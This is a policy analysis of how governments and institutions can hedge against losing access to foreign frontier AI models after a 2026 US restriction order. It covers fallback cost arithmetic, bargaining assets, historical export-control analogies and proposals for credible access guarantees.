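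Suppose a hospital network uses a hosted American model to sort referrals, draft letters and look for intruders in its computer systems. It is considering whether to keep an open model ready on domestic machines. All the inputs below are illustrative:

- The fallback costs $2 million a year, about half for chips and power and half for staff.
- Losing the foreign model costs $500,000 a day in overtime and delayed treatment if there is no fallback.
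- An outage lasts 20 days, slightly longer than the public's loss of Fable 5 in June 2026, so it costs $10 million in total.

Let *C* be the yearly cost of the fallback, *L* the loss from an outage, *p* the chance of an outage in a given year, and *q* the fallback's quality, measured as the share of the loss it prevents. The fallback pays for itself if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

A fallback is therefore worth its cost only if the chance of an outage is at least *C* ÷ (*q* × *L*). If the fallback prevents 60 percent of the loss, that minimum is 2 ÷ (0.6 × 10), or 33 percent.

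| Share of the loss the fallback prevents | Chance needed if outages last 20 days | Chance needed if they last 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 13% |
| 60% | 33% | 7% |
| 90% | 22% | 4% |

Partners in a network should probably not buy a mediocre fallback if they expect only short outages, but even a poor one can be worthwhile if they fear a long political dispute.

A contract with a second American supplier may be a cheaper option, since the June order affected only two models and competing American models stayed available. The contract might cost $200,000 a year and prevent 90 percent of the loss, in which case it would pay for itself at a 2 percent chance of an outage. But it would be useless if Washington restricted every American supplier. The network should therefore get the second supplier first and then estimate how likely it is to lose both. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at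 least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and an open-weight fallback. Many hospitals would rule out a Chinese service for patient records.

The network can reduce the cost of the fallback by using it every day. If the open model handled routine letters and saved $1.5 million in fees to the foreign supplier, the net cost would be $500,000. A fallback of 60 percent quality would then break even at an 8 percent chance of an outage instead of 33 percent. Daily use would also reveal faults before an emergency. Woodward and Rogoyski advise operators to keep the weights on their own machines, because a government can cut off a hosting service as easily as it can cut off access to a closed model.

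Ten hospital networks could save money by sharing engineers, but not by sharing one set of chips, since they would all lose the foreign model on the same day and need the chips at once. If a joint team cost $2 million instead of $10 million for ten separate teams, each network would pay $1.2 million a year, and the chance of a cutoff needed to justify a fallback of 60 percent quality would fall to 20 percent.

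A grid operator might get a different answer from the same formula. Suppose it uses the foreign model to detect attackers, and an outage of the model has a 1 percent chance of letting them cause a $1 billion blackout. The expected loss is again $10 million, but the fallback's quality is its chance of stopping that attack. An open model that writes excellent reports might stop only one such attack in five. The fallback would pay for itself only if an outage were certain every year. The operator would do better to spend the money on separating its control systems from the internet, installing patches and hiring people who can respond to an attack.

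These calculations treat a dollar of loss the same whether it comes from paperwork or a cancelled surgery. A hospital may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of deaths. The calculations also assume that the fallback's quality is fixed, but it falls behind as frontier models improve unless the network keeps replacing it with newer open models.

### Domestic assets as bargaining power

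Some dependent states have things the United States needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the lithography machines that print the smallest circuits on chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that states use such strengths to obtain enforceable guarantees of continued access when they buy American export packages.

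How much an asset is worth in a negotiation depends on how hard it is to replace, how soon its absence would hurt, and what withholding it would cost the owner:

| Asset | Could the United States replace it? | How soon would its absence hurt? | What would the owner lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography | Not for many years | Slowly, because installed machines keep working for a while | ASML's sales, and later Europe's own supply of chips |
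| South Korean memory chips | Only in part, since there are few other makers | Probably within months | Major exports, and goodwill from a military ally |
| Emirati or Kenyan energy | Yes, but new sites take years | At once for data centres already there | Rent, investment and its own computing |
| British testing skill | In part, with American agencies and private testers | Gradually, as developers miss flaws | Early knowledge of new models |

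Lithography looks like Europe's best asset but would be awkward to use. The United States can cut off access to a model within hours, while a halt in Dutch exports would take much longer to reduce the supply of chips. The halt would also hurt TSMC, which makes the Nvidia chips that Europe wants for its gigafactories. ASML's machines contain American technology, so the United States could retaliate against the company. The Netherlands would suffer most of the harm from a threat made on behalf of the whole European Union.

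There is little evidence from 2026 that these assets protect access to models. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan received no known exemption from the June order. However, no government appears to have publicly threatened to withhold anything, so their bargaining power seems to have gone unused rather than failed. Officials also wrote the order in a hurry and may not have considered what the allies could do in return.

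Energy and money have helped the UAE only in obtaining chips. A bargain is easier when the officials who decide what to give also care about what they would get in return. The Commerce Department can weigh Emirati investment against chip licences, but a data centre in Abu Dhabi is of no use to a cybersecurity official deciding who may test a model.

Testing skill fits that official's needs much better. It is also most valuable when used regularly, because testers who stop seeing new models lose their expertise. Britain could therefore offer a standing exchange in which it gets early access to new models and returns test results within a fixed number of days. Both countries could benefit from this exchange, though threatening to withhold the testing would give Britain little leverage, because American agencies could manage without it.

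A working fallback strengthens any of these offers, because a government that has one can afford to wait for better terms.

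## Whether partners can rely on promised access

A government that can withdraw access keeps control of its technology, but that power gives its partners a reason to build or buy something else. The power becomes less useful as more of them do so. Economists call this a commitment problem, because the sharer would gain if partners trusted it to use the power sparingly, but it can't easily prove that it will. The gain can be large. In the earlier bargaining example, a partner with a fairly good open model would accept conditions three-quarters more burdensome if the chance of a withdrawal fell from 20 to 5 percent.

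*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this problem for a dominant country that supplies financial services. The country's power over a customer is the difference between what the customer earns with the service and without it. Other governments respond by subsidising domestic services and restricting the foreign one. In the simplest version of the model, they all cut themselves off completely, which leaves every country worse off than if nobody had used or feared coercion. If the dominant country can bind itself to coerce less, more customers stay and both sides gain.

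The model also suggests that a small alternative supply can protect a customer surprisingly well. Suppose a customer spends a share *s* of its budget on the dominant supplier and can partly replace it with others. In a standard model of this kind, losing that supplier multiplies the cost of the same output by

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(*e* − 1))

where *e* measures how easily one supplier can replace another. With an illustrative value of 3 for *e*, the results are:

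| Share bought from the dominant supplier | Cost after losing it |
|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 times as high |
| 85% | 2.6 times as high |
| 50% | 1.4 times as high |

A customer that started at 95 percent would cut the extra cost by more than half if it moved a tenth of its spending elsewhere in advance. For AI, as in the bargaining example, the result would vary by task.

### Cutting off and watching

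*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how ordinary business creates this kind of power. Companies build centralised systems because they are efficient, and new users join the systems that already have the most users. A few hubs, many of them in the United States, end up handling most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. The state can also collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few observers can watch everyone else.

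The state also needs domestic laws that let it give orders to the hub. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could both watch other countries and cut them off through SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments. On the internet, the United States could watch other countries but lacked the domestic institutions to cut them off. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was an attempt to cut foreigners off, and the dispute over export law was about whether American officials had the power to do so.

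The risk of surveillance has received less attention than the risk of losing access. A foreign bank that uses an American company's hosted model to look for flaws in its software sends the company its code, and the company also handles the list of flaws the model finds. Anthropic's October rules generally require members to let the company keep data on their use, and American courts can order American providers to hand over data they store abroad. Even a partner with reliable access might therefore prefer to run its own copy of the model.

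A hospital can change AI models without consulting any other hospital, whereas a bank cannot leave SWIFT on its own because it needs to reach other banks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the hub in AI is a handful of products and the cloud computers that serve them, rather than a network. Because customers can leave one at a time, a threat to cut them off is weak wherever another model would do the job.

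### Four earlier cases

| What governments withheld | What others did | How long it took | Where the likeness to AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear weapons knowledge, from all other countries, starting in 1946 | Britain built its own bomb and then regained American help | 6 years to a British test, 12 to the 1958 agreement | An old bomb still deters, but an old model soon falls behind |
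| Western computers, machine tools and other goods, from the Soviet bloc, through the committee known as COCOM | Allies helped but sought exceptions, and the Soviet bloc copied and smuggled | COCOM lasted from 1950 to 1994 | COCOM controlled shipments, not a running service |
| Accurate civilian GPS signals, until 2000 | Europe built Galileo | 17 years from the proposal to the first services | Satellites last for years, and a receiver can use several systems at once |
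| Strong encryption in American software for export, until about 2000 | Foreign programmers wrote their own | A few years | Encryption is cheap to write and run |

**Nuclear secrecy.** Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American wartime bomb project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the two countries had no say in the project's decisions and could not get the bomb after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the exclusion into law. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress allowed the United States to share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress", and Britain and the United States signed an agreement that July.

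Britain had other reasons to build a bomb besides the American law. It had announced an atomic research centre in October 1945, before the Act, and its leaders wanted both a deterrent against the Soviet Union and the standing of a great power. Canada also lost access but never built a bomb. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 also made Washington keener to cooperate. Still, Britain got American help only after showing that it could manage alone. Few states could do the same with AI, because after training their first frontier model they would have to keep paying for new ones.

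In COCOM, America's partners helped it withhold technology. COCOM had no treaty and worked by consensus, so the United States had to persuade the other members. In 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions that COCOM had placed on China. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Their governments told them to carry out their contracts, and he lifted the restrictions that November. Allies accepted controls they had helped to set far more readily than they accepted the pipeline restrictions.

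The Soviet bloc copied IBM computers but stayed behind the West, so export controls probably slowed it without stopping it. Such measures are easy to overestimate at first. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) collects early descriptions of American sanctions on Huawei, including "lethal blow". Huawei survived and became China's leading maker of AI chips.

Until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, which could put a receiver's position wrong by about 100 metres. The European Commission proposed a European system, Galileo, in 1999, and Europe went ahead with it after the degradation stopped. Woodward and Rogoyski give too much weight to the threat of denial when they argue that the mere possibility was enough to make allies and rivals build their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The Commission also wanted contracts for European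 industry and a share of a growing market, and the Soviet Union had launched the first GLONASS satellites in 1982 for military reasons.

In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. This was a much more believable promise than a decision to keep that ability but leave it switched off, because no later president could reverse it with an order. By then, Europe had already launched the first test satellite for its own navigation system.

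American export rules limited much software to 40-bit encryption keys, which university researchers could break within hours by 1997. Two programmers in Australia wrote a free version of the main encryption system for websites in 1995, and its successor, OpenSSL, became one of the most widely used encryption libraries in the world. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and the government dropped most of the limits in 2000. Weak export versions stayed in many products for years, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them, so the restriction had also made Americans less secure.

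Encryption software resembles open-weight models, which anyone can copy, more than it resembles frontier models, because two people could write it but could not train a rival to Claude.

### Whether customers switched after June 2026

Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the Peterson Institute for International Economics, argue that unexplained restrictions push users towards rival suppliers. They also report that the French president publicly warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says European and Asian customers are now looking to "less erratic" suppliers, and that China already has a larger share of the global AI market. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries may choose Chinese AI over American.

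Usage data do not show that the order caused a shift. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the previous week all came from Chinese companies. But Dragoman, a consultancy, found that four of the five most popular models there were already Chinese in early June. All five were Chinese by July, but that was only one more, and Chinese companies were releasing cheap and capable new models at the time. The ranking also cannot support CEPA's claim about the global market, because it leaves out direct sales.

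Most evidence about governments up to August 2026 consists of complaints and predictions, rather than cases of a ministry replacing an American frontier model with a Chinese one because of the order. Allied governments mainly tried to get their access back. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union was offered Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it days later. According to the consultancy Dragoman, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had also spent months securing access for their agencies and banks. Dragoman estimates that the best American models are eight to ten months ahead of China's, which is a strong reason for a cyber agency to wait rather than switch.

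The rising share of national AI projects with no disclosed foreign partner may partly reflect hedging. But governments usually plan such projects for months, so they must have begun many of them before the order.

Chinese supply is not guaranteed either. According to a Financial Times report discussed by the research firm Trivium China, China's commerce ministry was talking to large technology companies about tighter export controls on AI models and chips. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that Beijing might also stop releases if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Moving from hosted American models to open Chinese ones therefore protects a customer from a sudden loss of service, but not from falling behind.

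Fable 5 came back after 18 days, but a cloud contract that promises 99.9 percent availability allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. For most offices the outage was an inconvenience, but a security team could have lost its best tool in the middle of an attack. Customers also didn't know in June how long the outage would last, so they had to prepare for a longer one.

American companies have a strong commercial reason to keep serving foreign customers, who bring in a growing share of their revenue. This restrains officials less, because their jobs do not depend on Anthropic's sales. The order took effect against the company's wishes, although lobbying and lost sales may have helped to shorten it. Woodward and Rogoyski expect officials to use the same power again, because governments tend to reuse tools that have worked before.

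The American government takes similar precautions. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems. An ally that did the same would be following American practice, even if it spent some of its money on non-American suppliers.

The order might still have been worth the lost trust if it had kept a dangerous capability from rivals for long. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States would do better to regulate it at home. They are probably right about the long run, but a delay of a few months can help defenders.

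### Promises that partners could believe

| Design | What it would bind | What the sharer would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Officials, to stated grounds for restricting a model and restoring access | The freedom to improvise or bargain over each case |
| Notice periods | The government, to wait before a restriction starts | Surprise and speed |
| Guaranteed access for allied defenders | The government, to exempt named organisations from wider restrictions | The option of a complete cut-off |
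| Weights in a partner's secure facility | The sharer, to leave a working copy with the partner | Most of its power to withdraw |
| "Chips for Peace" | Member states, to common safety rules, shared benefits and coordinated export controls | Some control over chip exports, and money |
| A US-led allied project | The United States, to terms agreed before allies invest | Exclusive use and some secrecy |

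Published criteria protect partners only while the document that contains them remains in force. A president can cancel an executive order in a day, and the Biden administration's detailed framework for chips never came into effective use. The review agency that Rasser proposes would therefore be established by law. It could open a 72-hour emergency review of a reported danger and then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish written findings within 30 days, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and closer monitoring, and officials could use the strongest measures only against an acute threat.

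The agency would probably be built around the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has about 30 staff, and would need far more money than the centre gets now. Rasser puts the centre's total funding since 2024 at about $30 million and cites an estimate that it needs $84 million a year. He also wants allied governments to recognise each other's security evaluations, which would give them some influence over the standards. Congress could still change the law, but would have to do it publicly.

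A notice period before access ends would give customers time to test a fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski advise customers to ask for notice in their contracts, but a company cannot promise to ignore a government order, so the government would have to promise notice itself. A long notice period for everyone would let a hostile user copy as many answers as possible before the deadline. It would be safer to give vetted partners 30 days' notice and keep the right to suspend other accounts immediately.

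**Guaranteed access for allied defenders** would probably give the most reassurance for the least loss of control. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that national cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders keep access even when everyone else loses it. On 26 June, within two weeks of its first order, the Commerce Department exempted a list of named organisations. A list agreed in advance could take effect immediately. A jailbreak that helps criminals is little reason to cut off a vetted agency that already has permission to use the model for hacking tests. The sharer would lose some ability to punish an ally by cutting off its defenders, but doing that would also expose shared networks to attack.

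**A copy of the weights** in its own facility would protect a partner from sudden cut-offs and routine American monitoring of its prompts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes letting licensed companies or agencies in partner countries hold weights from a joint project. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the model or retrained it for dangerous uses, much as nuclear inspectors check fuel today. But the partner could end the agreement and keep the weights.

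Special hardware might offer a compromise. The same proposal describes chips that work only if their digital approval is regularly renewed. If each approval lasted six months, the sharer could refuse to renew it but could not stop the model immediately, so the hardware would enforce a notice period. Engineers have yet to show that such chips would withstand a government with years to tamper with them.

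*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that member states regulate frontier AI to a common standard, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems from non-members. The name comes from "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology under safeguards. Benefits could include subsidised access to models, computing power reserved for a country's use or cash. Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja (2024), in *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"*, discuss building data centres in recipient countries to run models. These can be much smaller than the data centres used for training.

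O'Keefe wants procedures that restrain powerful members from acting alone, and suggests that the group might at first resemble COCOM. The group could expel a state that broke the rules and cut off its chips. That threat would work against a country that buys chips, but hardly against the United States. Only members that control essential parts of the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, could seriously penalize Washington for breaking its promise. He also warns that a member could leave with weights or chips it had already received, so the other members would probably prefer benefits that stop when cooperation does.

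*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an allied project that would train frontier models jointly, with money and chip technology from American allies. Partners could use the models through a central service or perhaps hold the weights through licensed bodies. But the United States would make the decisions and host the training computers, while allies would have a right to be consulted and could leave. The main safeguard for allies is that they would invest in stages, so if Washington broke the terms after the pilot, they could refuse to pay for the next, much more expensive computer.

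The proposal takes as its model the F-35 fighter programme, which sorts partners into three tiers that reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and when they get the aircraft. The proposal does not set out similar tiers for AI. In 2019 the United States removed Türkiye from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air defences, although Türkiye had helped pay for the aircraft and made parts for it. American officials had a serious security reason, because the Russian system might have gathered information about the F-35. An ally joining an AI project would therefore need to know in advance which purchases or policies could end its access, and whether it would get its money back.
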